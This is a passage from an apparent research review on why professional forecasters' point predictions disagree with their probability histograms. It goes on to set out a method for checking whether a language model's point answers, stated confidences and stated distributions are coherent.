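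The growth result depends heavily on using the mean as the benchmark. When Clements compares the predictions with the mode, the optimism disappears. At seven of the eight horizons, slightly more growth predictions are below the bounds on the mode than above them. Some forecasters may therefore be reporting the most likely outcome of a distribution with a long tail toward recession, which would look optimistic only when compared with the mean. The inflation predictions lean low on all three measures at nearly every horizon, so the evidence for a real lean is much stronger for inflation than for growth.

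Clements plots the failure rate for every forecaster and every survey, and finds that inconsistencies are spread across forecasters and quarters rather than concentrated in a few. The first quarter of 1990 stands out because 90% of the current-year inflation predictions were inconsistent with the histograms. But participation had dwindled just before the Philadelphia Fed took over the survey, and there were only 13 pairs of predictions and histograms that quarter. In every other quarter, fewer than half of these predictions were inconsistent.

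Comparisons between periods are harder to interpret because the survey's ranges have narrowed. They were two percentage points wide until 1991 and one point wide from 1992, except that the inflation ranges were half a point wide from 2014 to 2019. Depending on the horizon, 10% to 22% of inflation predictions fell outside the bounds on the mean in the first period, and 21% to 31% did in the last. Clements suggests that narrower ranges make the histogram harder to fill in. However, they also narrow the bounds, so more predictions would fall outside them even if the forecasters answered exactly as before.

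The direction of the inflation errors also changed in the last period, when more predictions were too high than too low at the longest horizons. At seven quarters, 16.5% were too high and 12.6% too low. At eight quarters, 15.8% were too high and 13.2% too low. Each comparison uses fewer than 200 pairs, so this may be noise. But US inflation was mostly below the Federal Reserve's 2% target in those years, so a higher figure was not obviously bad news.

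### Other surveys

The European Central Bank has run a similar survey for the euro area since 1999, with just under 60 respondents on average. Manzanares and García (2007), in *Reporting biases and survey results*, found the same bias in its forecasters' point predictions, which were too high for growth and too low for inflation compared with their own probabilities. The bias remained in every survey round when they averaged the predictions across the panel.

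In 2008, 2013 and 2018 the European Central Bank also asked its forecasters what their point predictions represented. The American survey lacks this information. Clements and colleagues report that most forecasters said the mean at first, but that more now say the median or the mode. The mean is therefore a reasonable benchmark for the early European results, but less so for later ones. Boero, Smith and Wallis (2008) found a broadly similar pattern in the Bank of England's Survey of External Forecasters, most clearly for growth.

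Ordinary households are also fairly consistent. *Internal consistency of household inflation expectations* (Zhao, 2023) examined the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations, which asks Americans for a single inflation figure and a histogram. Most gave a well-formed histogram centred close to their single figure, and people with higher incomes, more education and more financial literacy were more consistent. Roughly a fifth of answers were inconsistent even on a loose definition.

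Zhao also found that forecasters who were more likely to give consistent answers predicted inflation more accurately, in both their single figures and their histograms. This resembles the correlation between incoherence and error that Andrews and Sarkar found across language models. But Zhao found that an average of only the consistent forecasts was no more accurate than an average of all of them.

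## Why forecasters' two reports disagree

Forecasters may deliberately shift their point predictions, either to impress an audience or because some errors are worse for them than others. The histogram may also be inaccurate, because forecasters round its probabilities, don't update it or find it hard to fill in. A full explanation also has to account for why the point predictions are usually more optimistic than the histograms.

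### Strategic bias

Professional forecasters have reasons to care about more than accuracy. Clements (2008), in *Explanations of the inconsistencies in survey respondents' forecasts*, mentions that they may want to convince the market they are well informed or to attract media attention. He cites Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) and Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006).

A simple contest shows how publicity can distort a prediction. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that growth will be about 3%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a newspaper will praise whoever comes closest. If they all predict 3.0%, each gets a one-in-ten share of the praise. If one of them predicts 3.2% instead, she wins whenever growth is above 3.1%, which has a probability of 46%, and her expected squared error rises only from 1.00 to 1.04. Predicting 2.8% would have worked just as well, so the contest explains why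 predictions scatter but not why they lean towards good news. To lean that way, forecasters would need a further motive, such as pleasing clients who like good news.

Reputation can also have the opposite effect. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, describe models in which forecasters differ in the quality of their private information and want clients to think well of them. Their predictions may then be a biased reflection of that information. For example, a forecaster with sound but unusual information may tone down her prediction, because clients might take an extreme figure as a sign of incompetence.

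Answers to the Survey of Professional Forecasters are anonymous, so shading them brings no reward from clients or journalists. But Clements replies that respondents probably give the survey the same forecasts they publish elsewhere, and Elliott and colleagues also find this plausible. If so, the point predictions would have the same bias as the published forecasts, while the histograms would not, because forecasters seldom publish histograms. In his later study of the survey, Clements notes that the media discuss point forecasts but not histograms, which some respondents may produce only for the survey.

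Strategic bias could therefore produce a gap even in an anonymous survey, but Clements sets the idea aside in his 2008 paper without testing it. Anonymity also makes it hard for outsiders to compare a respondent's survey answer with the figure they gave clients.

### Asymmetric loss

Even a forecaster with no audience may shade a prediction if errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. This also complicates economists' usual test of whether forecasters are rational, which long predates their comparisons of point forecasts with histograms. The test checks that forecasters' errors average zero and could not have been predicted from what was known at the time. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002), in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*, point out that this is always a joint test of rationality and of the assumed loss function, which is nearly always squared loss.

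The problem is easy to see with a loss that grows with the square of the error but counts over-predictions one and a half times as heavily as under-predictions. At the best answer, a small change in either direction brings no benefit, which requires

average under-prediction = 1.5 × average over-prediction,

where both averages run over all the forecasts and count a miss in the other direction as zero. The errors of this perfectly rational forecaster don't average zero. They show a net under-prediction equal to one fifth of the average absolute error, and an ordinary test with enough data will call the forecaster irrational.

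Elliott and colleagues (2005) applied this to forecasts of US nominal output growth (growth not adjusted for inflation). They used 108 members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters who had each taken part in at least 20 quarters. Ninety of them under-predicted growth on average. A standard test for bias rejected rationality at the 5% level for 29 of the 108, when chance alone would produce about five rejections. Stricter tests, which also checked whether past errors, outcomes or forecasts could have predicted the new errors, rejected it for between 19 and 56 forecasters, depending on the variables included.

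The authors then assumed a squared loss with an unknown degree of asymmetry, estimated the asymmetry for each forecaster, and tested whether a single value could account for all of that person's errors. With two of the sets of variables, only seven and five forecasters failed the test at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. The asymmetry needed was also modest. Most estimates implied that over-predicting growth was between 1 and 2.3 times as bad as under-predicting it.

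They also found signs that loss functions differ between professions. The Livingston survey, an older survey of economists, records where its respondents work. Among respondents with enough forecasts, they rejected the joint hypothesis of rationality and symmetric loss at the 10% level for six of 15 bank forecasters, one of 12 industry forecasters and none of six academics. This fits the idea that academics have less reason to fear errors in one direction more than the other, but the groups are tiny.

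These results show that asymmetric loss could explain biased forecasts, but they don't establish that it does. Elliott and colleagues warn that their tests have little power with so few forecasts per person, so a forecaster who uses information badly can easily pass. In one calculation, an inefficiency of 3.5 standard errors was almost undetectable when the loss function was asymmetric enough to offset it.

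Asymmetric loss also doesn't easily explain the direction of the gap. A forecaster who considers over-predicting growth worse than under-predicting it should give a point prediction below the mean of her histogram, but the growth predictions that fail the bounds test are mostly above it. This conflict isn't conclusive, because nominal growth combines real growth with inflation. A forecaster who lowered her inflation prediction by more than she raised her real growth prediction would under-predict nominal growth overall.

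### Testing the gap against the spread

Forecasters who under-predict growth for years may have asymmetric losses, or they may just have had a run of pleasant surprises. Clements gets round this problem by comparing the point prediction with the forecaster's own histogram mean instead of the outcome. If asymmetric loss is the cause, the best answer is the mean plus a constant times the standard deviation, under the conditions explained earlier. The gap should then depend on the histogram's standard deviation and nothing else. He therefore estimates

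histogram mean − point prediction = a + b × standard deviation + c × latest actual value + error,

where the latest actual value is growth or inflation in the previous quarter, which forecasters already know.

A positive b means that the point prediction falls further below the mean as uncertainty rises, as it should if over-prediction is worse for the forecaster than under-prediction. A negative b means the reverse, and b is zero if the loss is symmetric. The coefficient c should be zero in every case. A forecaster may shade a prediction because the future is uncertain, but the histogram already reflects last quarter's inflation, so past inflation gives no reason to shade the prediction further.

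The advantage over realized errors becomes clear when the error is split in two:

outcome − point prediction = (outcome − histogram mean) + (histogram mean − point prediction).

The first part is the surprise, which has nothing to do with shading. It adds noise and can even create a false result. Suppose that a forecaster with symmetric loss always reports her mean, and that growth disappoints in the years when she is most uncertain. A regression of her errors on her uncertainty would show that she over-predicts more in uncertain years, as if she considered over-prediction the less serious error. Her gap is zero every year, so Clements's regression would correctly show no shading. This advantage depends on the assumption that the histogram accurately represents the forecaster's beliefs.

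Clements pooled the forecasters and ran a separate regression for each quarter of the year, using inflation surveys from 1968 to 2006 and growth surveys from 1981 to 2006. The table gives the estimates of b and c, followed in brackets by the ratio of each estimate to its standard error. An estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level if its ratio is above about 2 or below about -2.

| Forecast made in | Inflation: b | Inflation: c | Growth: b | Growth: c |
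|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.449 (3.8) | −0.048 (−5.5) | −0.169 (−1.4) | −0.067 (−4.0) |
| Second quarter | 0.113 (1.0) | −0.015 (−0.6) | −0.133 (−1.3) | −0.047 (−2.4) |
| Third quarter | 0.255 (1.7) | −0.005 (−0.2) | −0.035 (−0.5) | −0.057 (−1.4) |
| Fourth quarter | 0.109 (1.6) | −0.032 (−1.5) | −0.121 (−1.3) | 0.016 (0.6) |

b has the signs that asymmetric loss would need to explain the forecasters' optimism, with inflation predictions below the mean and growth predictions above it. But b is significant only for inflation in the first quarter, while c is significant both there and for growth in the first two quarters. For equally wide histograms, the first-quarter gap was about 0.4 points smaller when recent inflation was 10% than when it was 2%, and asymmetric loss doesn't explain that difference.

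A second version of the test checks only whether the point prediction was more optimistic than the bounds on the histogram mean allow, so it doesn't require estimating the mean itself. In this version, the standard deviation matters more consistently, for inflation in all four quarters and for growth in the first two. For first-quarter inflation forecasts, an extra half point of standard deviation multiplied the odds of an over-optimistic prediction by about 2.4. The latest actual value was still significant in the first quarter for both variables.

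Forecasters also differ from one another. When Clements let the coefficients vary by person, he rejected the hypothesis that everyone had the same ones, for both variables in every quarter. The average b for first-quarter inflation then fell to 0.30 and was no longer significant, but c was still significant.

Clements concludes that the results generally don't support asymmetric loss, and he repeats this conclusion in 2025. For inflation, where the lean is strongest, the main evidence for asymmetric loss is one significant coefficient that appears alongside another that should be zero. The test rules out only the loss functions that fit the formula. A forecaster with some other loss function, or with histograms that change shape, might have a gap that varies with recent inflation. A link with spread, like the correlations that Engelberg and colleagues found, is only weak evidence of deliberate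 shading.

### Rounding and stale histograms

Rounding is the easiest of the histogram explanations to dismiss. Many people give probabilities in multiples of 5% or 10%, but when the ranges are one point wide, moving 5% of the probability to the next range moves the mean by only 0.05 points. Clements notes that Engelberg and colleagues' results hardly changed when they allowed for rounding.

Outdated histograms are a more plausible explanation. A histogram takes more effort than a single number, so a busy forecaster might revise the point prediction after good news but resubmit last quarter's histogram. The point prediction would then look too optimistic even though the forecaster was not trying to flatter anyone. This would explain the direction of the gap if most of the news over the period was good.

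Early evidence suggested that forecasters update their histograms less than their predictions in response to news. Clements (2008) modelled each forecast as a mixture of the same person's previous forecast and the panel's current average, a stand-in for the latest news. In the second quarter, the current average had a weight of 0.85 in growth predictions but 0.74 in the means of growth histograms. For inflation, the weights were 0.86 and 0.80. The results for later quarters were mixed. The journal version, *Explanations of the inconsistencies in survey respondents' forecasts* (Clements, 2010), concluded that not all forecasters update their histograms as new information arrives.

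Clements (2012), in *Probability Distributions or Point Predictions*, found another difference in how forecasters revise the two reports. Forecasters should give new information more weight as the end of the year approaches, because current conditions predict the next few months better than the distant future. Individual forecasters' point predictions mostly followed this pattern, but their histogram means often did not. Clements rejected the hypothesis that forecasters gave news the same weight in both reports in their last revisions of the year. This shows that forecasters revise histograms less coherently, though not necessarily too slowly.

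When Clements tested staleness more directly in 2025, he found no support for it. Depending on the horizon, forecasters left only 6% to 14% of growth histograms and 8% to 18% of inflation histograms unchanged from the previous quarter. He measured the size of the other revisions with the Wasserstein distance, which compares each percentile of the old histogram with the same percentile of the new one to measure how far the histogram has moved. If a histogram shifts by one percentage point without changing shape, the distance is 1.

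If staleness causes the inconsistencies, they should be most common where histograms have changed least. The table shows the percentage of point predictions within the bounds on the mean, grouped by the size of the histogram revision:

| Forecast | Smallest quarter of revisions | Middle half | Largest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, four quarters ahead | 82.7% | 85.5% | 74.9% |
| Growth, one quarter ahead | 93.7% | 97.3% | 82.4% |
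| Inflation, four quarters ahead | 77.3% | 79.4% | 71.8% |
| Inflation, one quarter ahead | 87.4% | 90.1% | 82.9% |

The two reports were least consistent after the largest revisions. For growth, this was true at six of the seven horizons. Uncertain times could cause both larger revisions and more mistakes, so Clements also compared forecasters who answered the same survey. Larger revisions were still associated with more inconsistency. For forecasts of the current year, an extra percentage point of movement in the histogram roughly halved the odds that the two reports would agree.

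Clements also found that each report seemed to lag behind the other, which is what random errors in both would produce. Among people answering the same survey, those who raised their current-year growth prediction by an extra percentage point had a point prediction about 0.25 points higher relative to their histogram mean. For inflation, the figure was 0.19. Taken alone, these figures suggest that the histograms were stale. But when Clements used the change in the histogram mean as the measure of news, the *point predictions* seemed to lag, by 0.39 points for growth and 0.36 for inflation. If errors are the reason, the larger figures in this second test suggest that the histograms contain more of them.

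Staleness can't be the main cause of the inconsistencies if they are at least as common among forecasters who have just redrawn their histograms. The 2025 test doesn't prove that every forecaster keeps histograms up to date, however. A small revision may be the correct response to a quiet quarter, but some unchanged histograms surely reflect inattention. Forecasters who left one histogram unchanged were also several times more likely than chance to leave the other unchanged.

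### Complexity of the task

A forecaster who spreads the probability over eight ranges has to keep track of eight numbers and their combined effect on the mean. The 2008 paper by Clements shows a sharp rise in optimistic inconsistencies with the number of ranges used. These are selected figures for 1992 to 2006:

| Ranges with some probability | Growth predictions above the bounds on the mean | Inflation predictions below the bounds on the mean |
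|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 10% |
| 3 | 9% | 12% |
| 4 | 19% | 16% |
| 5 | 23% | 24% |
| 6 | 37% | 34% |
| 10 | 57% | 50% |

The last row covers only 49 growth forecasts and 20 inflation forecasts, but the trend is clear well before that.

But forecasters who use many ranges are usually also more uncertain, and asymmetric loss predicts a larger gap for uncertain forecasters too. To try to separate the two effects, Clements first compared histograms with the same number of ranges. Among those from 1992 to 2006 with three ranges, the median variance was 0.29 when the point prediction was too optimistic and 0.22 when it was consistent, for both growth and inflation. Uncertainty therefore seems to matter even when the number of ranges is fixed.

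Second, Clements used the switch from two-point to one-point ranges in 1992. A histogram covering three two-point ranges usually expressed much more uncertainty than one covering three one-point ranges. If uncertainty were the cause, optimistic inconsistencies should have been more common in the earlier period for the same number of ranges. They were about equally common for two or three ranges and less common for four or five. This favours complexity as the explanation, though Clements calls the evidence mixed. One could also object to comparing the two periods because two-point ranges give wider bounds, which are easier to satisfy.

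In 2025 Clements wrote that inflation inconsistencies were roughly twice as common with the half-point ranges of 2014 to 2019 as with the two-point ranges of 1981 to 1991. The ratio depended on the forecast horizon, from about 1.3 at four and eight quarters to 3 at two quarters. He takes this as support for the complexity explanation, though here too the width of the bounds accounts for some of the difference.

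Each time the survey halved the width of its inflation ranges, forecasters used only about one more range on average. At a horizon of six quarters, they used an average of 3.0 two-point ranges, 3.8 one-point ranges and 4.7 half-point ranges. To express the same uncertainty, they would have needed roughly twice as many after each halving. Lower uncertainty about inflation may explain part of this. Clements also cites a suggestion by Glas and Hartmann that some respondents fill in a fixed number of ranges whatever their width. Someone who always uses four would state half as much uncertainty after the ranges were halved, even if their beliefs hadn't changed.

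Forecasters' reliance on judgment helps explain such slips. Clements cites a survey of Blue Chip forecasters, another American panel, in which 51% named judgment as their most important technique, 28% named econometric models and 21% named time series analysis. Someone who relies mainly on judgment has to produce a point prediction and a histogram separately and make them fit, whereas a single statistical model would produce both together, already matching.

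Complexity alone can't explain why the mismatches lean towards good news, because arithmetic mistakes should go in both directions. The histograms themselves may be part of the reason. Clements (2025) mentions the possibility that forecasters who lived through the high inflation of the 1970s gave it too much weight in later histograms, but he doesn't test this explanation.

### Which report is closer to the truth

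If forecasters shade their point predictions away from what they believe, those predictions should have a larger average squared error than their histogram means, because the mean of an accurate distribution minimizes that error. In the 2008 paper, Clements found the opposite. The table shows the average squared errors for all forecasts:

| Forecasts | Point prediction | Histogram mean |
|---|---|---|
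| Inflation, 1968–1981 | 1.37 | 1.61 |
| Inflation, 1981–1991 | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| Inflation, 1992–2006 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Growth, 1981–1991 | 0.58 | 1.08 |
| Growth, 1992–2006 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

Luck is unlikely to explain why the optimists' point predictions were more accurate. If the economy did better than forecasters really expected, an optimistic prediction would have been closer to the outcome whatever the reason for it. But Clements divided the inconsistent pairs into ten groups by variable, period and direction. The point predictions had the smaller average squared error in nine of them, including most of the groups where the point was the gloomier of the two reports. The tenth group contained only 21 forecasts.

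Another objection is that he had to estimate the histogram means by assuming that the probability in each range sits at its midpoint. He therefore repeated the comparison for inconsistent pairs in a way that strongly favoured the histograms. He used the actual outcome, which no forecaster knows in advance, to choose the value within the bounds on the mean that gave the smallest error. The point predictions were still more accurate in five of the ten groups and about as accurate in a sixth.

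The later data confirm the ranking, though the largest differences are misleading. Clements finds that one quarter ahead, the median squared error of inflation point predictions was a tenth of the figure for histogram means. Much of this gap must come from the histogram format. A forecaster who is certain that inflation will be 2.1% can only put 100% on the range from 2% to 3%, and the midpoint of that range, 2.5%, is 0.4 points above her actual forecast. At longer horizons, where the format matters less, the error of the inflation point predictions was 7% to 15% smaller than that of the histogram means, and the two reports were about equally accurate for growth.

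Clements also scored the whole histograms, using a rule that penalizes probability more heavily the further it lies from the range where the outcome fell. This avoids estimating a mean. He compared forecasters within the same survey, so they all faced the same economic conditions. Those whose two reports disagreed had significantly worse histograms in seven of eight comparisons for growth and seven of eight for inflation. In first-quarter growth forecasts, the penalty was typically about 35% smaller for consistent forecasters.

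Consistent and inconsistent forecasters differed much less in their point predictions. For inflation, consistent forecasters' point predictions were significantly more accurate in only one of the eight comparisons, and significantly less accurate in another. For growth, consistent forecasters did better in five of the eight, so inconsistent forecasters also tended to make somewhat worse point predictions. Clements's conclusion that inconsistencies generally reflect poor histograms is therefore better supported for inflation than for growth.

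The histograms were also biased. In his 2012 paper, Clements calculated the probability each histogram had placed below the eventual outcome. If the histograms were accurate, these probabilities would be spread evenly between 0% and 100%. But in the first-quarter growth histograms, outcomes fell too often in the top quarter of the forecaster's distribution, and many histograms put too much probability on high inflation. Between 47% and 75% of the frequent respondents failed a test of their first-quarter growth histograms, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The exact share depended on how he spread the probability within each histogram range.

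Engelberg and colleagues inferred that point predictions may have a favourable bias, but Clements argues from these results that the histograms have an unfavourable one. Accuracy can't prove which report a person believed, because a forecaster can sincerely hold a pessimistic view that turns out to be wrong. But if the histograms were the true beliefs and the point predictions were deliberate distortions, it would be strange for the point predictions to be more accurate so regularly. In people, a gap between the two reports doesn't show that the point prediction is the distorted one.

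One respondent's answers from 2000 illustrate the danger. In the first quarter, this person predicted inflation of 1.74% and put 85% of the probability on 1% to 2%. In the second quarter, the same person predicted 2.02% but split the probability evenly between 3% to 4% and 4% to 5%. The histogram's mean had jumped from about 1.7% to 4.0%, although the latest quarterly figure put inflation at an annual rate of only 1.5%. Clements, who presents the case as an illustration and not as typical, thinks the point predictions may be the better guide to what this forecaster expected. Someone who saw only the second survey might instead suspect that the forecaster feared high inflation and preferred not to say so.

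## Running the check on a language model

An examiner can run the check on a model in six steps. Researchers have published methods for most of them, though some of those methods are for human forecasters, and nobody seems to have combined all six:

| Step | What the examiner does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Elicit | Requests a point answer, a confidence and a distribution | Published prompts for each request; the combination is an adaptation |
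| 2. Repeat | Makes each request several times | Published practice |
| 3. Validate | Checks that the stated probabilities form a distribution | Published practice |
| 4. Locate | Finds where the point answer falls in the distribution | The bounds method of Engelberg and colleagues, adapted from human forecasters |
| 5. Compare | Compares the confidence with the distribution's probability for the same answer | Adapted from the paraphrase test in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* |
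| 6. Pool | Looks for a consistent direction across questions, and for a gap that grows with the spread | Tests by Engelberg and colleagues and by Clements, adapted from human forecasters |

### Wording the requests

All three requests must be about exactly the same quantity. "Inflation next year" could mean the average for the year or the rise from one December to the next, and a model that interprets it differently in two conversations will look incoherent. For *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate 178 statistics, such as average salaries or cholesterol levels in particular groups. The researchers had to specify the units and explain that the model should describe its uncertainty about the group's average, not the variation between individuals. Even so, they excluded Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, because it misread the units and made errors orders of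 magnitude larger than the other models did.

The request for the point answer should include a directive, such as a request for the median. Directives are easy to get wrong. One prompt in *OpenEstimate* requests a "best guess (mean)" but then describes it as the most likely value, which is the mode. For a skewed quantity, no single number can fit both descriptions.

A directive also makes the question less like the ones users ask. Few people who want an inflation forecast mention medians, and the answers they get are the ones that matter for honesty. The examiner should therefore run the check both with and without a directive. If telling the model to give the median removes the mismatch, the mismatch probably came from the ambiguity of the original question or from an attempt to suit the user. If the mismatch persists, ambiguity can't explain it.

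The confidence request has to state the answer and the margin, as in "What is the probability that inflation will be within half a percentage point of 2.4%?" Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, similarly require stated confidence and token probability to refer to the same answer to the same question when they compare the two. The reply should be a number, because even phrases with fixed definitions are too coarse for detecting small gaps. For example, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) defines "Very good chance", one of its ten phrases, as anything from 70% to 80%.

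Another option is to fix the probability and let the model choose the interval. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) used this method on rough-estimate questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o mini's intervals contained the true answer 63% of the time at a requested level of 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. If a model hardly responds to the requested level, its "99% interval" is weak evidence of what it considers 99% likely. Fixing the margin and asking for the probability avoids this problem.

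### Choosing a format for the distribution

The model should state its distribution, because alternatives such as token probabilities measure something else. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests how well models simulate human behaviour, reports that stated distributions did better than token probabilities for every instruction-tuned model it covered. Token probabilities also depend heavily on the preceding text. For the same answers, Kim and Kang found an average token probability of 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced each answer.

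Repeated sampling is no better. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compares two ways to get a distribution over 300 airports from Llama-3.3-70B. Asking repeatedly for one destination produced the same few names, while asking once for the whole distribution produced a varied one. Sampling would also take thousands of calls to estimate the rarer outcomes reliably.

For questions with categories or short factual answers, the model can list candidate answers with a probability for each. The prompt should require the probabilities to sum to 1, as the prompt in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* does. Unless the question supplies every possible answer, the list also needs that prompt's "None of the above" option. Without it, the model has to divide all the probability among the candidates it lists, which inflates the probability of its point answer. In that paper, removing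 the option from open-ended questions increased the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 33 to 50 points for a small Qwen3 model, and from 10 to 13 points for GPT-4.1.

Asking a model for several candidates can also change its answer. On olympiad problems, the small Qwen3 model was right 73% of the time when it gave one answer with a confidence, but only 67% when it gave a distribution. The researchers attribute this to step-by-step mathematics usually leading to one result, which leaves few plausible alternatives to list. A mismatch on such questions may come from the awkward format.

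A histogram is one of three formats for numerical questions. With a histogram, the bounds method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution inside each range, but the examiner's choice of ranges may influence the model's answer. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reports that models' estimates moved towards numbers in the prompt, and that longer reasoning did not reduce this effect. If the ranges run from 1% to 6%, a model may centre its distribution near 3.5% because that is the midpoint. The examiner can test for this by moving the ranges up or down by a point or two, which shouldn't change the median. If the top and bottom ranges are open-ended, the mean has no limits, so it helps to ask the model first for the lowest and highest possible values.

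With quantiles, the examiner doesn't have to suggest any ranges. Renda and colleagues ask for the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. The examiner can compare the median directly with the point answer, but the confidence is harder to check. If the interval from 1.9% to 2.9% includes the 25th and 50th percentiles but not the 5th or 75th, it could hold anywhere from 25% to 70% of the probability.

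If the model gives its distribution as a named curve with parameters, the examiner can calculate the exact mean, mode and probability of any interval. However, the model has to use the parameters correctly. The first parameter of a lognormal curve is the *logarithm* of the median, so a model that enters 30 for a median of $30 has given a median of about $10 trillion. Renda and colleagues warn against this mistake in their prompt. The choice of curve also restricts the distribution's shape. If the model picks a normal distribution, the mean, median and mode are identical, so the examiner can't tell which one the point answer represents.

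Renda and colleagues tested versions of all three ways of getting a curve from a model (direct parameters, quantiles, and a mean with a standard deviation) on GPT-4o and o4-mini, and found no important difference in accuracy or calibration. They did not test coherence, but their result suggests that the examiner can choose the format that best suits the coherence test. For numerical questions, a histogram is the best main format, with quantiles from a separate request as a second measurement.

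Professional forecasters' distributions were often worse than their direct answers, but this may not hold for a language model. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) cites an experiment by Goldstein and Rothschild in which people expressed a whole distribution through a graphical interface. Statistics computed from these distributions were more accurate than answers to direct questions about the statistics, so a good format may reverse the ranking.

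### One conversation or several

If all three requests are in one conversation, the model's first answer becomes part of the input for the other two, and the model can make its later answers match the first. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, measured how strongly a visible answer affects the next one. They asked models about the latitudes of cities and then let them reconsider, usually with advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when they hid its first answer and 13.1% when they displayed it. When they displayed the answer and gave no advice, the model never changed it.

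Models also tend to be more confident in answers presented as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented identical answers to exam questions either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Across six open models, confidence on a percentage scale averaged 18 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's reply. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 11 points.

Other text in the conversation can affect confidence too. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models gave the same partial reasoning higher confidence, on average, when they had additional context. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), a small study, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on open-ended questions fell from about 87% to 78% over five turns of conversation. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant overall change.

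Separate conversations prevent the model from copying its earlier answer, and *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* uses a separate query for each question. However, a model may give slightly different answers each time even if nothing is wrong. Agreement within one conversation is weak evidence of coherence because the model could have copied, but a mismatch there is strong evidence of incoherence. Agreement across separate conversations is better evidence of coherence, though a small mismatch may be random variation.

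Separate conversations are the better default, with a single conversation as an extra condition. The request for the distribution should not mention the point answer. The confidence request has to mention it, which can be done in several ways. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* shows the question with "your previous answer". Kim and Kang insert the answer without saying who wrote it and let the model write only the probability. When they reinserted a model's own answer this way, the model's confidence changed by at most 2.2 points in any of their settings.

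It also helps to ask about the interval without calling it anyone's answer: "What is the probability that inflation will be between 1.9% and 2.9%?" If the reply matches the histogram but the model reports much higher confidence when the interval is called "your answer", it is probably overrating its own answers. This variant is an adaptation, but it adds only one question.

### Repeating the requests

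Three repetitions are common in published work. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) uses three calls for each of 6,075 survey forecasts and reports that about 96% of the variance was between different forecasts rather than between repeated calls. The remaining 4% gives repeated calls a standard deviation about a fifth of the overall one (the square root of 0.04). If the forecasts vary widely across survey responses, that spread could still be larger than the gap an examiner is looking for.

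The examiner needs to measure the variation between runs in the same units as the gap. Suppose that repeated point answers to one inflation question have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and the means of repeated histograms have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If the runs are independent, the difference between one answer and one histogram mean has a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.2²), or 0.36 points. A single gap of 0.8 points would be suggestive but not conclusive. With ten repetitions of each request, the standard error of the average gap falls to 0.11 points, and an average gap of 0.8 points would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

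Averaging the distributions themselves is riskier because the result can be a distribution the model never stated. If one run gives 100% to the range from 2% to 3% and the next gives 100% to the range from 3% to 4%, the average is an even split between the two ranges. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) describes a method that averages three stated distributions, which is reasonable if the aim is a better estimate, but a coherence check should test each histogram separately and then average the results.

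The examiner also needs to know how often answers fail by chance. The examiner can estimate this by computing the median of a histogram from one run and testing it against a histogram from another run, as if it were a point answer. If 10% of these substitutes fail, a failure rate of 12% for the real point answers is unremarkable. This baseline is an adaptation, similar to one used by Kumaran and colleagues. They measure how often a model changes a hidden answer after receiving no advice, which reflects random variation and sensitivity to small changes in the prompt.

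Turning off the randomness in a model's answers is not a good substitute for asking it repeatedly. Most models have a *temperature* setting that controls how randomly they choose each token, and at zero they always choose the most probable one. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) distinguish this "greedy" answer from the mean and median of a model's sampled answers. They suggest that the greedy answer is a by-product of generating text one token at a time.

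Suppose a model writes numbers digit by digit. In 40% of samples its answer begins with 2, spread evenly from 2.0 to 2.9. In 35% it is exactly 3.0, and in 25% it begins with 4. The greedy answer starts with 2, the most probable first digit, and might be 2.4, which appears in only 4% of samples. Both the median and the most common answer are 3.0.

### Checking that the distribution is valid

Probabilities must not be negative and must add up to 1, apart from small rounding errors. Ranges must not overlap or leave gaps, and the prompt should specify which range a boundary value such as 3.0% belongs to. Quantile values must rise from the lowest quantile to the highest.

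If the model also names a type of distribution, its quantiles must fit that type. An example in *OpenEstimate*'s quantile prompt breaks this rule. It gives 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30 degrees as the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of a normal distribution. The 25th and 75th percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 3.0 degrees, but the 5th and 95th imply about 2.4. The difference is small, but a model that imitates the example could fail a strict test because of the prompt.

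Researchers often repair faulty distributions. The method in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* rescales improper ones and discards unusable replies. For a coherence check, the examiner should count the faults before repairing anything, because a total of 120% is itself an incoherence. Rescaling is also not equivalent to having the model produce a proper distribution. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, the average gap between GPT-4.1's confidence and its accuracy on open-ended questions was 10 points when the prompt required a total of 1. Without that requirement, the gap was 17.5 points, and rescaling reduced it only to 12.5.

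Discarding unusable replies can also bias the results if models produce them most often on the hardest questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) handles this by reporting the share of usable replies for every combination of model, dataset and wording, and leaving out combinations where that share is below 80%. Phi-4-mini's share fell to 75.6% after a superficial rewording of the questions.

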